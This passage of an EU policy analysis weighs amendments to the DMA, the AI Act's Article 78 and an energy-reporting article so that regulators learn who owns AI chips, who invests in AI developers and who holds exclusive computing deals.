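Parliament and the Council could amend Article 15 to make operators of large data centres report their AI chips by owner and main tenant. Operators already report energy data under the EU's energy-efficiency rules, so they could add the new figures to the same return with little extra work. But this would cover only data centres in the EU, and most of the leading developers' chips are elsewhere, so the return from developers would still be necessary. For comparison, the Commission expects the whole proposal to require 25 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from existing jobs.

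#### Changes to the DMA and the AI Act

Legislators could extend Article 14 of the DMA to minority investments in AI developers and to large exclusive computing contracts. A minimum value of, for example, €100 million would spare gatekeepers from reporting small investments. The extended rule would have covered Microsoft's largest investments in OpenAI, and those of Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and no one would have had to decide whether they amounted to control. Investors would argue that publicity could scare off start-ups' funders, so the Commission could keep the reports confidential and publish only totals. The rule would still not cover deals that involve no gatekeeper.

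The simplest amendment would add a sentence to Article 78 of the AI Act allowing the AI Office to give competition officials information about ownership, computing power and exclusive contracts, and allowing those officials to use it in their own cases. Providers might then be less candid in safety discussions with the Office, for fear of starting an antitrust case. Legislators could limit that risk by excluding test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards from the exchange.
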